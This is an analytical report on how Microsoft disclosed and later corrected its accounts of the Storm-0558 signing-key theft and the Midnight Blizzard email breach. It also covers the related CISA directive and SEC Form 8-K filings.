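Microsoft keeps the systems that sign tokens in a production environment, separate from its corporate network. To enter production, staff need a background check, a dedicated account, a secure workstation and a hardware login device. They can use email, video meetings and the web on the corporate network but not in production, because malware often gets in that way. Under Microsoft's policy, key material should never leave production, so the company had to explain how a key could have reached the corporate network.

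Microsoft gave this sequence:

1. In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed and produced a crash dump.
2. Such dumps are supposed to leave out secrets, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of two operations) let the key into this one.
3. Microsoft's systems did not notice the key in the dump.
4. The dump, which Microsoft believed at the time to hold no key, went from production to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where engineers look for the causes of crashes.
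5. A scan for stray credentials missed the key there too.
6. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.
7. The group used that account to take the key.

Microsoft presented the first six steps as findings. It introduced the crash with "our investigation found" and the crash dump's move with "we found", and it described April 2021 in passing as "when the key was leaked to the corporate environment". It marked only the last step as uncertain. Because of its log retention policies, it had no logs "with specific evidence of this exfiltration", but it called this route the "most probable mechanism".

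That admission was useful because it made clear that Microsoft could not prove the theft, but it also understated how much evidence was missing. As The Stack pointed out the following April, anyone reading the post would have assumed that Microsoft had the dump, had found the key in it and lacked only a record of the hackers taking it. Such a dump would have made the theory strong, because it would have shown that the key was somewhere a known intruder could reach. Microsoft had no such dump, so it knew only that an intruder had access to a place where the key might have been. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company had only theorized that a leak of this kind was technically feasible.

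### How readers took the post

Many people treated the case as solved. An unnamed commentator quoted in The Stack said the post had "reset the bar" for transparency in incident reporting. iTnews' *Crash log exposed Microsoft Outlook keys to threat actor* gave the key in the crash dump and the compromised engineer's account as "the root cause". TechTarget counted six security mistakes that had led to the theft. The CyberWire's *How a Chinese threat actor got a Microsoft signing key* was more careful and called Microsoft's account an "argument to best explanation", meaning that Microsoft had chosen the explanation that best fitted the facts but had not proved it.

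Researchers at Wiz praised Microsoft's openness but thought the post raised as many questions as it answered. They wanted to know when the group had taken over the engineer's account, whether other keys could have leaked the same way, and whether the group had compromised anyone else at Microsoft. They also noted that Microsoft had found the group in its corporate network but had published no new technical indicators, such as server addresses, that would help others search for the group. Since Microsoft said its investigation was over, Wiz assumed the company had no more evidence to examine and doubted that anyone would ever know for certain how the group got the key.

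But Wiz also listed as new information that the dump had "contained" the key. Even these skeptical readers questioned only the step that Microsoft itself had marked as doubtful.

Wiz then used the explanation to advise other organizations to delete crash dumps regularly and to store keys in hardware security modules, devices that hold a key so that it never appears in a dump. Both measures make sense however Microsoft's key leaked. But Wiz also advised organizations to search their logs from April 2021 to June 2023, and it took the starting date from the crash. Microsoft had issued the key in April 2016. If the key leaked some other way, the group might have had it before the crash, and the few customers with logs that old would have started their search too late by following this advice.

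### The addendum of March 12, 2024

Microsoft put its correction at the top of the original page and left the September text below it. Readers could compare the two, but people who had read the post in September could easily miss the change.

| Subject | September 6, 2023 | March 12, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The dump | A crash in April 2021 produced a dump that held the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
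| The race condition | It let the key into the dump | It affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it |
| The move to the debugging network | It happened, consistent with "standard" debugging processes | Microsoft did not prohibit such moves in the past, so it could have happened; Microsoft prohibits them today |
| Scans for stray credentials | They missed the key; Microsoft has corrected this | Scanning technologies have limitations, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them |
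| The engineer's account | The group used it to reach the dump, most probably | The group used it to reach key material in a debugging environment, by the "leading hypothesis" |
| The investigation | Concluded | Ongoing |

Microsoft introduced these changes as "further information" and said it wanted to "clarify and ensure the accuracy" of the post. It did not say in the addendum that the September account had been wrong. It also understated its earlier claim, writing that the September post had stated that the hackers' access "may have resulted from a crash dump". In September, Microsoft had called that route the most probable one and had presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding.

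Microsoft also said that it was updating the post based on what it had learned since September 6. That is a strange way to describe the missing dump, because if investigators had still not found it by March, they could not have found it by September. Perhaps the writers believed that a colleague had found it, or a plausible scenario came to be stated as a finding as the draft passed between teams. Neither Microsoft nor the board has explained how the error happened.

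Crash dumps were supposed to leave out secrets, and in September Microsoft said a race condition had allowed the key into this one. In March, it said the race condition had no effect on whether the key was in the dump. It offered no other reason the key would have been there, so the crash dump theory had lost its mechanism as well as its evidence.

The word "standard" caused a similar problem. In September, Microsoft wrote that the dump had gone to the debugging network and that this was consistent with its standard processes, which sounds like an account of a real event. In the correction, Microsoft said it had meant only that its rules did not forbid the move, so this event too was now only a possibility.

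### What was left of the fixes

Microsoft wrote "this issue has been corrected" five times in the September post and ended it with a list of four improvements. The addendum affected three of those improvements.

The first improvement Microsoft described to customers was that it had "identified and resolved" the race condition that allowed the key into crash dumps. Microsoft later said the race condition had not done this. It may well have fixed a real fault that let dumps out of the secure environment, but that would be a different fix from the one it described.

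Microsoft had also improved how it prevented and detected keys in crash dumps. This was probably worth doing, but customers no longer had reason to think it closed the route the hackers had used. The third improvement was better scanning for keys in the debugging environment. Microsoft had marked the scanning problem as corrected in September, but in March it said it was still discovering limitations.

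The repaired software library was the only improvement left. It addressed what the hackers could do with a stolen consumer key but did nothing to prevent another theft.

After March 2024, none of the four listed fixes addressed a known cause of the theft. Microsoft had made other improvements to its key systems, which it mentioned in the September post and described elsewhere. Some of these may have closed the route the attackers used, but nobody could check that without knowing what the route was.

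### The 188 days

The board's report gives most of what is publicly known about the delay:

- September 6, 2023: Microsoft publishes the crash dump explanation.
- Soon afterwards: Microsoft realizes that it has no evidence of a dump containing the key.
- November: Microsoft tells the board that the post is inaccurate. It says that it is considering a new or updated post but has not made any decisions.
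- Date not given: The board asks follow-up questions about the post. Microsoft replies in writing that describing its deliberations "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information". It will continue to assess the post, including whether to update it, "upon completion of the investigation".
- March 5, 2024: Microsoft tells the board in writing that it intends to publish an update "in the near future".
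- March 12: Microsoft adds the correction to the page.

The board also reports, a little inconsistently, that in November Microsoft already intended to publish an update soon. If so, Microsoft took about four months to publish it.

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers. It may have covered what Microsoft's lawyers were saying about whether and how to change the post, which Microsoft declined to describe. But privilege does not generally protect the underlying facts, and Microsoft had already told the board the important fact, that it had found no such dump. The reply may explain why Microsoft would not discuss its deliberations with the board, but it does not explain why customers had to wait for the correction.

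Microsoft's other reason for the delay was that it wanted to finish investigating first. It may reasonably have feared having to correct its explanation twice. But in the post still on its website, Microsoft was telling customers that the investigation had concluded. It also published the correction before it had finished, writing in the addendum that its investigations were ongoing.

Microsoft did not need a new theory to correct the page. In September or October, it could have added the sentence "We have not found a crash dump containing the key," which was true then and still true in March.

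The board wrote that Microsoft corrected the post only after the board's "repeated questioning" and as it was concluding its review. The addendum appeared eight days before the date on the board's report, which supports the board's belief that its pressure prompted the correction but does not prove that Microsoft would otherwise have left the post alone. In its statement to reporters after the board published, quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board slams Microsoft security failures* (2024), Microsoft wrote about its engineering work and did not mention the late correction.

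### Whether the errors mattered

Early in the review, Microsoft told the board that the errors in the September post were "not material". That term has a specific meaning in securities law, but the board does not say whether Microsoft meant it in that sense. The board responded by asking whether the errors mattered to customers.

There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's view. In November it told the board that its continuing investigation had not changed its findings on how many customers were affected, how badly, or when. It had already blocked the stolen key, repaired the faulty check and replaced other signing keys, and it was issuing the new ones from infrastructure it considered safer. None of this depended on the crash dump. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, relayed his team's explanation that the change gave nobody "useful or actionable information", according to the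 transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025).

The board replied that losing a key is serious, but losing one "through unknown means is far more significant", because nobody can then be sure the way in is closed.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much difference knowing the cause can make. Suppose a hospital keeps its email with a cloud provider that has lost a signing key, and it wants to estimate the chance that the thief's route is now closed. For each possible route *i*, it takes the probability *pᵢ* that the thief used the route and multiplies it by the probability *cᵢ* that the provider has since closed it. Then it adds up the results:

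P(closed) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

The provider has fixed its handling of crash dumps, and the hospital gives that fix a 95% chance of working. The provider has also made general security improvements, which the hospital thinks have a 50% chance of closing any other route.

If the hospital knows that the key leaked in a crash dump, only that route matters, and there is a 5% chance that it is still open.

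If there are instead four equally likely routes, and the crash dump is only one of them, the chance that the thief's route is closed falls to 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.50, or about 61%. The chance that it is still open is about 39%, nearly eight times as high as before, even though the provider has done the same work in both cases.

A careful reader who noticed the words "most probable" might have given the crash dump an 80% chance. That reader would have put the chance of an open route at 14%, still well under half of 39%.

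The result depends heavily on how well the general improvements work. If they had a 90% chance of closing each of the other routes, the chance that the route used in the theft was still open would be about 9% with four equally likely causes, compared with 5% with a known cause. Microsoft's view that the error changed little would then be close to right. But a customer can only make this calculation if it knows that its safety depends on the general improvements. The board read Microsoft's September statement as implying that the company had identified and corrected the specific problems that led to the theft.

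The example also leaves out what else the hackers might already have taken. If the key leaked in one dump from one system, investigators can limit their search to the other keys that were in that system's memory when it crashed. They can't narrow the search this way without knowing how the key leaked. In September 2023, Wiz found that at least one signing key on Microsoft's current lists had also been there in October 2022. It recommended replacing that key as a precaution, although it thought a similar incident was unlikely. The board confirms that Microsoft replaced other keys during its response to the intrusion, but does not say that Microsoft replaced all of them.

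The correction could have changed how far customers trusted Microsoft's cloud and how far back they searched their logs, although it gave most of them nothing to install or switch off. The board overstated one point when it wrote that customers had been left thinking Microsoft had "conclusively identified" the cause, since Microsoft had called the route probable. However, the press coverage shows that many readers did get that impression.

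The board recommended that cloud providers promptly correct "significant factual inaccuracies" in their statements. This lets the provider judge first whether an error is significant, and Microsoft had already judged that this one was not important. A safer rule would require providers to correct any claim they had presented as a finding and let customers decide whether the error matters.

### Is the crash dump still the leading theory?

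The board and Microsoft give different impressions of what the company now believes. According to the board, Microsoft concluded that the crash dump theory was "no longer any more probable than other theories" after realizing that it had no evidence of the key in a dump. In the addendum, however, the first thing Microsoft listed as unchanged was its "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let key material leave the signing environment and that someone had then accessed it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineer's account.

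Both can be true if the hypothesis covers more than the crash dump. Microsoft referred to "key material" without mentioning a dump, so the hypothesis would also cover a key that reached the debugging environment in some other file. The possible routes through that environment could together be more likely than the alternatives, even if no single route stood out. In that case, Microsoft kept the outline of its September explanation but dropped the part it had presented as a finding.

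The board seems to have read the addendum differently. It complained that Microsoft "did not recant" the crash dump theory as a likely root cause. The board only paraphrased Microsoft's view of the probabilities, so it is hard to tell exactly what the company said. Microsoft may also have changed its mind before March.

The group's takeover of the engineer's account is at least circumstantial evidence for the crash dump suggestion. There is no evidence for another of Microsoft's hypotheses, that the thief had a quantum computer, so The Stack went a little too far when it wrote that the crash dump suggestion had no more hard evidence behind it than any of the others. The suggestion is weak on the earlier step, in which the key leaves production. When the board finished its review, Microsoft had shown it no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly, in a dump or otherwise.

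Later statements did not establish how the group got the key. At the June 2024 hearing, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, said that "we still do not know" how it had done so. Later that year TechTarget reported that the investigation was still going on. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, still referred to attack vectors that "we suspect" the group had used, almost two years after the company discovered the theft.

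By then Microsoft had taken measures that relied less on knowing how the key was stolen. It had moved the keys that sign access tokens into hardware security modules and a protected part of Windows, with automatic rotation. It had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted while they run. If these protections work as intended, they make it harder to steal a key by several routes, including through a crash dump.

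## Midnight Blizzard: a breach of executives' email that grew as Microsoft reported it

In November 2023, Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that its crash dump explanation was inaccurate. Late that month, Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft and used the account to reach senior executives' email. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and announced it a week later.

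### From a test account to executives' mailboxes

The test account belonged to an old tenant (a separate area of Microsoft's cloud) that staff used only for testing. Anyone with the account's password could log in, because it did not require a second proof of identity.

Password spraying normally produces many failed logins. In its January 25 guidance for security staff, Microsoft (2024) explained that the group had tried only a few passwords on a limited number of accounts, which avoided triggering account lockouts. The group had also routed its traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people were using, so a list of suspicious addresses would not have helped.

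A test account should not lead to an executive's mailbox. This one did because of an old test application. In Microsoft's cloud, programs can hold permissions of their own under a standard called OAuth, so that a scheduling tool, for example, can read a calendar without knowing its owner's password. The guidance describes how the group used this system:

1. From the test account, it found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
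2. It created more applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
3. It used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.
4. The new applications logged in to Exchange Online and collected email.

Midnight Blizzard did not need the executives' passwords to read their email, just as Storm-0558 had not needed the officials' passwords. Microsoft did not explain in the guidance why a test application had so much access.

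Microsoft wrote on January 19 that the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability" in its products or services. This was right in the usual technical sense, because the software did what its settings allowed, but Microsoft had chosen those settings. It said that if the same team set up such a tenant today, the company's current rules would require a second login step, which suggests that the newer rules had not been applied to older systems. Robison (2024) pointed out in *Microsoft says senior leadership team emails accessed in ‘nation-state’ hack* that Microsoft had written in 2021 that it was "auditing unused privileged accounts".

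This time Microsoft found the intruders itself, after about seven weeks, by comparing how programs were reading mail with what it knew of the group's habits. Microsoft said in the guidance that it had made the logging its investigators used available to more customers in 2023. One of the searches it recommended relies on the MailItemsAccessed log. If that log was among those made more widely available, many customers on the standard license were still waiting for it.

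### What Microsoft announced in January

In its post of January 19, Microsoft said the group had got into "a very small percentage" of corporate email accounts and taken some emails and attached documents. The accounts belonged to members of the senior leadership team and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. Microsoft wrote that there was no evidence "to date" that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. It promised to notify customers if they needed to do anything.

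Microsoft did make clear that it was still investigating. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), a securities filing made the same day, it said its account of the stolen email was based on "preliminary analysis" and that it had removed the group's access to the email accounts on or about January 13.

Robison quoted the "no evidence" sentence without its qualifier, "To date", and reported that Microsoft had promptly shut the intrusion down, although the filing's claim covered only the email accounts. The same article quoted the security expert Alex Stamos, who wrote that Microsoft "owes all of us a much more detailed description of what happened". Microsoft provided part of that description in its guidance six days later and also disclosed there that the group had been targeting other organizations.

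More seriously, Microsoft did not say in the January post that the stolen email might include messages from customers, although it did address whether the group had entered their systems. Executives, lawyers and security staff often write to customers, so Microsoft must have known this was likely even before reading the messages. A customer who had emailed Microsoft a password would have wanted to know that week.

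### What changed on March 8

On March 8, 49 days after the first post, Microsoft reported that "in recent weeks" it had seen evidence that the group was using information from the stolen email to gain, or try to gain, further access. The group had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. It was also trying to use secrets from the email, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft. Some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, had grown as much as tenfold between January and February.

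Microsoft made another "no evidence" statement, but it covered less than the January one, which had covered customer environments, production systems, source code and AI systems. Microsoft now reported that the group had reached source code. It replaced "customer environments" with "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" and no longer mentioned production systems or AI systems. The omission does not show that the group had got into either, but a customer comparing the two posts could not tell whether the January assurance about them still held.

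A Microsoft spokesman would not describe the source code or say what the hackers could now do with it (Bajak, 2024, *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*). Intruders can search source code for flaws to exploit and for passwords that programmers sometimes leave in it. Amit Yoran, the head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of making misleading statements that "purposely obfuscate the whole truth". He had criticized Microsoft's secrecy before, and his quoted remarks contain no evidence that the company meant to mislead anyone.

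Microsoft explained in its January 25 guidance how the group got in through the test account, but Bajak also wrote that the company had never elaborated on this. The mistake suggests that people who follow the main announcements may miss an explanation in a technical post for security staff.

### Was the January statement wrong?

The group may have reached the source code after January 19, in which case Microsoft's statement was true when the company made it. The group may have reached the code earlier without Microsoft noticing, in which case the statement was already false but matched what the company knew. Or Microsoft may have had evidence of the access and left it out.

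There is no public evidence that Microsoft knew. In its amended filing of March 8, Microsoft wrote that it had determined "since the date of the Original Filing" that the group was using the stolen information to get into source code and internal systems. If that is true, the January sentence matched what the company knew when it published it. But the filing covers only when Microsoft discovered the access, not when the group first got in. The group had been inside the mail system for weeks before January 13 and could have immediately tried any password it found there, so it may well have gained access before Microsoft published the January sentence.

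An intrusion at the Department of Veterans Affairs makes the assurance about customer environments easier to test. Department officials said the hackers found a set of its credentials in the stolen email and used them around January to enter a test environment in its Microsoft cloud account (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024, *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*). They stayed for one second, probably to check that the credentials worked.

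If this happened before January 19, the group was already in a customer environment when Microsoft wrote that it had no evidence of such access. Otherwise, the assurance was accurate for a few weeks at most. The harm appears to have been slight, since the department found no sign that the group had taken other credentials or sensitive email.

Microsoft notified the department in March, but the officials did not give the day, so it is unclear whether the company knew of the one-second visit when it published on March 8. Even if it did, the March sentence may be defensible, because the hackers had logged in to the department's account with a genuine credential, and Microsoft could say that this did not compromise the system hosting the account. Microsoft repeated the sentence to The Record in August 2024, a month after the department's version of events appeared. It was evidently using "compromised"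 in a narrow sense that few customers would guess.

### What "no evidence" can tell a reader

The value of a "no evidence" statement depends on how likely the investigators were to have found evidence if there was any to find. Suppose a customer thinks there is a probability *p* that the group reached source code. Let *d* be the chance that, if it did, investigators would have found signs of this by the day of the statement. If the company then truthfully reports no evidence, the customer's new estimate should be:

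P(access, given no evidence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the customer's starting estimate is 40%. If the investigators had a 90% chance of finding the traces, the statement lowers the estimate to about 6%. If they had only a 30% chance, it falls to about 32%, which tells the customer little. If the relevant logs do not exist, the chance of finding the traces, *d*, is zero and the estimate stays at 40%.

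On January 19, *d* was probably low. Microsoft had been investigating for one week, and the group had hidden its traffic among that of ordinary users and read executives' mail for weeks before anyone noticed. In the Storm-0558 case, *d* was even lower because Microsoft had no logs that could show how the key had left, so finding no evidence for a particular route did little to rule it out.

Such a statement also covers only the past. Attackers can use a password from a stolen email weeks later, so even a perfect search on January 19 could not have ruled out further intrusions in February.

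Microsoft could have told readers which systems it had checked, how far back its logs went and how much of the stolen email it had read. It had reason to be cautious about the first two, because Midnight Blizzard wanted to know what Microsoft knew about it, and a list of checked systems would have shown the hackers where the company had not yet looked. Admitting that it had not yet read most of the stolen email, if that was true, would have helped the hackers much less and given customers reason to change any passwords they had emailed to Microsoft.

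### The emergency directive of April 2024

In Emergency Directive 24-02, CISA gave federal agencies more detail about what the group had taken. CISA published the directive on April 11 and warned that organizations outside the federal government might also be affected. The agencies had already received it, since their first status report was due on April 8.

According to CISA's *ED 24-02*, the group was using login details from the stolen email "to gain, or attempt to gain, additional access to Microsoft customer systems". In its March post, Microsoft had reported actual access only to its own systems. The directive does not establish that the group got into customers' systems, since its wording also covers failed attempts, but it states the danger to customers more plainly than Microsoft's post did.

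By this time, CISA and Microsoft had notified every agency whose correspondence they had identified as stolen. The directive required any agency that learned a password, key or token was in the stolen email to deal with that credential immediately. By April 30, that agency also had to reset credentials in the applications concerned, shut down applications it no longer needed and search its login records for misuse. Every affected agency, whether or not it knew of an exposed credential, had until the same date to identify the full content of its stolen correspondence and analyze the possible damage.

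Three months after Microsoft detected the intrusion, agencies were still finding out which of their messages Russian intelligence had. Microsoft agreed to help by supplying metadata (such as a message's sender, recipient and date, but not its text). It would give agencies the metadata for their stolen messages that contained login secrets. It would provide metadata for the rest of the stolen federal correspondence if a joint investigative task force asked.

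CISA was to report on the agencies' progress to the secretary of homeland security and the White House budget office by September 1, 2024. In January 2026 it closed the directive along with nine others. In the announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, CISA said that this directive and two others, one of which dealt with Midnight Blizzard's SolarWinds operation, had achieved their objectives, had requirements that no longer matched current risks, and were obsolete because practices had changed. CISA did not say in the announcement how many agencies the theft had affected or what they had found.

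### The notices of mid-2024

Microsoft sent another round of notices in the last week of June 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024). Some recipients already knew that the breach had affected them and now learned which emails the group had read, while others learned for the first time that they were affected.

The notice told customers that Midnight Blizzard had accessed emails between them and Microsoft. It included a link for naming someone to review those emails in a system Microsoft had built for the purpose. Employees learn to distrust unexpected emails that contain alarming news and a link, and some recipients asked on Reddit whether the notice was a phishing attempt. The review system was sensible, since attaching sensitive messages to an ordinary email would have been unsafe. But a year earlier, victims of Storm-0558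 had ignored genuine warnings because they looked like spam, so Microsoft had reason to expect that customers would doubt the notice.

Insurance Journal (2024) reported that more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas received notices. The Texas General Land Office learned that the group had 11 of its emails, mostly about technical support. Steve Pier, an official at the state's information technology agency, said the exposed messages appeared so far to be routine. He also objected to any suggestion that the state had been careless, saying that Microsoft had been breached, not Texas.

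Two more federal bodies, the Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, confirmed to Gorrivan and colleagues in early July that they had received notices from Microsoft. The media agency said it had lost no security data or sensitive personal information.

The group obtained corporate email and data on individuals from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, according to an official description cited in The Record's *Russian spies hacked UK government data and emails earlier this year*. A government spokesperson said there was no evidence that the hackers had entered the ministry's own systems. The ministry reported the incident to the data protection regulator on May 2, 2024. British law allows 72 hours for such a report, so if the ministry met the deadline, it did not learn that personal data was involved until the end of April. The regulator decided to take no action.

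Most of the organizations that spoke publicly described minor losses. But they are a small group and may be unrepresentative, because Microsoft declined to name the customers it had notified, and organizations that lost something important would have had less reason to talk. Neither Microsoft nor CISA appears to have published a total for the mailboxes, messages or customers involved.

### Faster with the public, slower with customers

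Microsoft did better than in the Storm-0558 case on two of the three measures of speed below.

| | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| First alert to public announcement | 25 days | 7 days |
| Public statement to correction or update | 188 days | 49 days |
| First alert to notices for affected organizations | About 3 days for the first | About 2 months for Veterans Affairs, more than 5 for some others |

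The first comparison makes the later case look slightly better than it should, because in 2023 Microsoft had reason to say nothing publicly until it had blocked the stolen key, whereas in January 2024 it had cut off access to the mailboxes within about a day.

The second and more telling difference is when and where Microsoft published what it had learned. It learned of the wider Midnight Blizzard intrusion during the 49 days and disclosed it in a new post with its own title. With Storm-0558, it knew for at least four months that its crash dump explanation was inaccurate before it added a note to the old page on March 12. Microsoft had left that explanation on its website, knowing it was inaccurate, when it cited its commitment to "responsible transparency" in the January post about Midnight Blizzard.

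Customers fared worse in the Midnight Blizzard intrusion than in Storm-0558. Microsoft could identify Storm-0558's victims by searching its logs for the misused key, while it had to go through the messages Midnight Blizzard stole to find the secrets in them. That work could explain why Microsoft took months to tell customers exactly what they had lost. But the addresses on the messages were enough to show which customers had written to the affected mailboxes, and Microsoft could have sent all of them a short warning in January.

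## The 8-K filings and what US securities law asked for

A new federal rule on reporting cyberattacks to investors had applied to Microsoft for 25 days when the company detected the Midnight Blizzard intrusion on January 12, 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted the rule in July 2023, adding Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to Form 8-K. Microsoft reported the intrusion under that item on January 19, although it had not found any material impact.

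### What the rule requires

Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a listed company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC (2023) first proposed that companies also disclose whether intruders had taken data and whether the company had fixed the problem. It dropped those requirements after commenters warned that detailed answers could help attackers. Item 1.05 also doesn't expressly require companies to disclose the root cause.

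The SEC applied the Supreme Court's general definition of "material" to cyberattacks rather than writing a special one. Under that definition, a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important, or if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. For events that might not happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and the size of its effects. Companies should resolve doubts about materiality in favor of investors.

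Under a purely financial test, a company of Microsoft's size would have to report almost nothing. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2024), its shares had a market value of $2.8 trillion. A breach that cost it $1 billion would equal about 0.04% of that, equivalent to a $36,000 loss at a company worth $100 million. The SEC refused to set a numerical threshold, partly because some serious harms are hard to quantify. Companies also have to consider damage to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and possible lawsuits or government investigations.

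A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. In *Cybersecurity Disclosure*, Erik Gerding (2023), who then headed the SEC division that reviews companies' filings, stressed that the four days do not run from the incident or its discovery. The rule sets no fixed limit on the time between discovery and decision, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay". It would break this requirement if, for example, it put off a meeting of the directors' committee that had to decide, or rewrote its response procedures to give itself more time.

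A company cannot wait until it knows everything about an incident before deciding whether it is material. The SEC gave the example of an attack on what a company considers its "crown jewels", which the company may know enough to call material while it is still investigating.

If some of the required information is missing at the deadline, the company must say so in the filing. It must then amend the filing within four business days after the company determines the information or the information becomes available.

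The SEC also allows a company to delay its report if the attorney general determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days and a second up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the attorney general can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond these 120 days needs the SEC's approval.

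Cloud customers can also have a duty to report. Commenters asked the SEC to exempt breaches of systems that belong to someone else, but it refused, reasoning that a reasonable investor would care about stolen data wherever the company kept it. A breach at a cloud provider might therefore require a filing from the provider, the customer, both or neither. The SEC generally does not expect a customer to inquire beyond its usual channels with the provider, so the customer's disclosure to its investors depends largely on what the provider has told it.

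### Why Storm-0558 brought no Item 1.05 filing

Larger companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until December 18, 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* (2023). Microsoft had disclosed Storm-0558 five months earlier. Midnight Blizzard also got into Microsoft before the compliance date, but Microsoft discovered the intrusion afterwards.

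Before then, the SEC and its staff had told companies in guidance from 2011 and 2018 that general disclosure rules could oblige them to report a material cyberattack, for example where leaving it out would make their other statements misleading. But no heading or deadline applied specifically to cyberattacks, and companies that reported them mostly did so in their annual reports.

Item 1.05 might not have changed the timing much if it had applied in the summer of 2023. If Microsoft had decided on June 27, when it gave the incident its highest urgency rating, that the intrusion was material, its four business days to file would have ended on July 3, eight days before it went public on July 11. Microsoft finished blocking the stolen key on July 3, so a filing that day would not have alerted the hackers while they still had a working key. Microsoft could have asked for a national-security delay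 if it had needed longer.

The rule would have had less effect on the crash dump explanation. A company can describe an incident's nature, scope, timing and impact without saying how the intruder first obtained a key. Microsoft published its theory in a blog post, so the duty to amend an Item 1.05 filing would have covered the error only if Microsoft had repeated the theory in such a filing or if the true cause was material information missing from the filing. Microsoft told the board that the errors in the post were "not material", and under the rule Microsoft itself would have made the initial judgment about materiality.

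### What Microsoft filed and what it only furnished

Microsoft submitted its Form 8-K at 4:39 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, January 19, after the stock market closed. This was the fourth business day after it detected the intrusion, because Monday was a public holiday. The filing would therefore have met the rule's deadline even if Microsoft had found the incident material on the day it discovered it. The cover gave January 17 as the date of the "earliest event reported", but Microsoft did not explain what happened that day. It may have been when the company decided to file.

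Under the heading for material incidents, Microsoft wrote that the intrusion "has not had a material impact on the Company's operations". It said it had not yet determined whether the intrusion was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its financial condition or results. It did not say whether it considered the incident itself material, which is the decision that triggers the rule. A reader could infer from the heading that Microsoft considered the incident material, or from the text that it had not yet decided.

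The document had two parts with different legal consequences. Microsoft *filed* the text under Item 1.05 and *furnished* its blog post as an exhibit under Item 7.01, a heading companies use to give information to all investors at once. Investors who trade in reliance on a misleading statement in a filed document can sue under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act. Filed text can also become part of the documents under which a company sells new securities, where the liability is stricter. Furnished text avoids both kinds of liability unless the company chooses otherwise, and Microsoft included the standard clause saying so.

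The general ban on securities fraud covers statements a company furnishes, as it covers posts on the company's website. But a person suing over a furnished statement usually has to prove more than one suing over a filed statement, including that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

Companies had asked the SEC to let them furnish Item 1.05 reports instead of filing them, as they could with Item 7.01 reports. The SEC refused because it thought filing would make the reports more accurate and reliable. It had allowed furnishing under Item 7.01 so that companies could volunteer information without appearing to admit that it was material.

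The table shows where Microsoft put its main statements.

| Date | Filed under Item 1.05 | Only in the furnished blog post |
|---|---|---|
| January 19 | A "nation-state associated threat actor" took information from employees' email | The group was Midnight Blizzard, which Russia sponsors. There was no evidence "to date" of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems |
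| March 8 | The group used what it took "to gain, or attempt to gain" access to some source code repositories and internal systems | It had actually gained access to some of them. Some of the secrets in the stolen email came from customers. There was no evidence that Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems had been compromised |

In January, then, the assurance about source code and AI systems appeared only in the part of the 8-K that carried lighter liability. Nothing suggests that Microsoft put it there for that reason, since it attached the whole post, which was a normal use of Item 7.01. Still, investors had weaker legal grounds to rely on the most reassuring sentence Microsoft published that day, which the company had to revise seven weeks later.

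### The March amendment

Microsoft amended its filing at 8:58 a.m. on March 8, before the market opened. This time it mentioned source code in the filed text, but the phrase "to gain, or attempt to gain" could describe a group that had tried and failed. The plain statement that the group had got in appeared only in the furnished post.

In January Microsoft wrote that it had not yet determined "whether" the incident was reasonably likely to have a material financial impact. Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A* (2024), filed in March, replaced "whether" with "that". The January wording meant that the question was still open. The March wording would also be true if Microsoft had investigated and thought a material impact unlikely, though "yet" suggests that it had not finished. The change may only reflect a lawyer's preference, but it made the filing less informative because investors could no longer tell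 whether Microsoft had an answer.

Microsoft also said in the amendment that it might publish further updates directly to customers or on its security blogs, so investors who wanted to follow the incident would have to read those as well. The most detailed account of how the group got in had already appeared that way, in the technical guidance of January 25.

### What Microsoft told the SEC's staff

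In a letter of June 17, 2024, the SEC (2024) asked why Microsoft had made the filings under Item 1.05 when it had found no material impact on its operations and had not determined the impact on its finances. The SEC's staff also noted that Microsoft had said in its quarterly report for the period to March 31 that the incident had harmed its reputation and customer relationships and might continue to do so. They asked whether that harm was likely to be material.

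Microsoft (2024) replied on June 28 that it had filed because of the uncertainty. It had considered financial and other effects and had been unable to determine any material impact, but the incident was "significant and complex" and the investigation was continuing. It quoted the SEC's instruction to resolve doubts in favor of investors. It did not believe the harm to its reputation and customer relationships was reasonably likely to have a material impact on the company.

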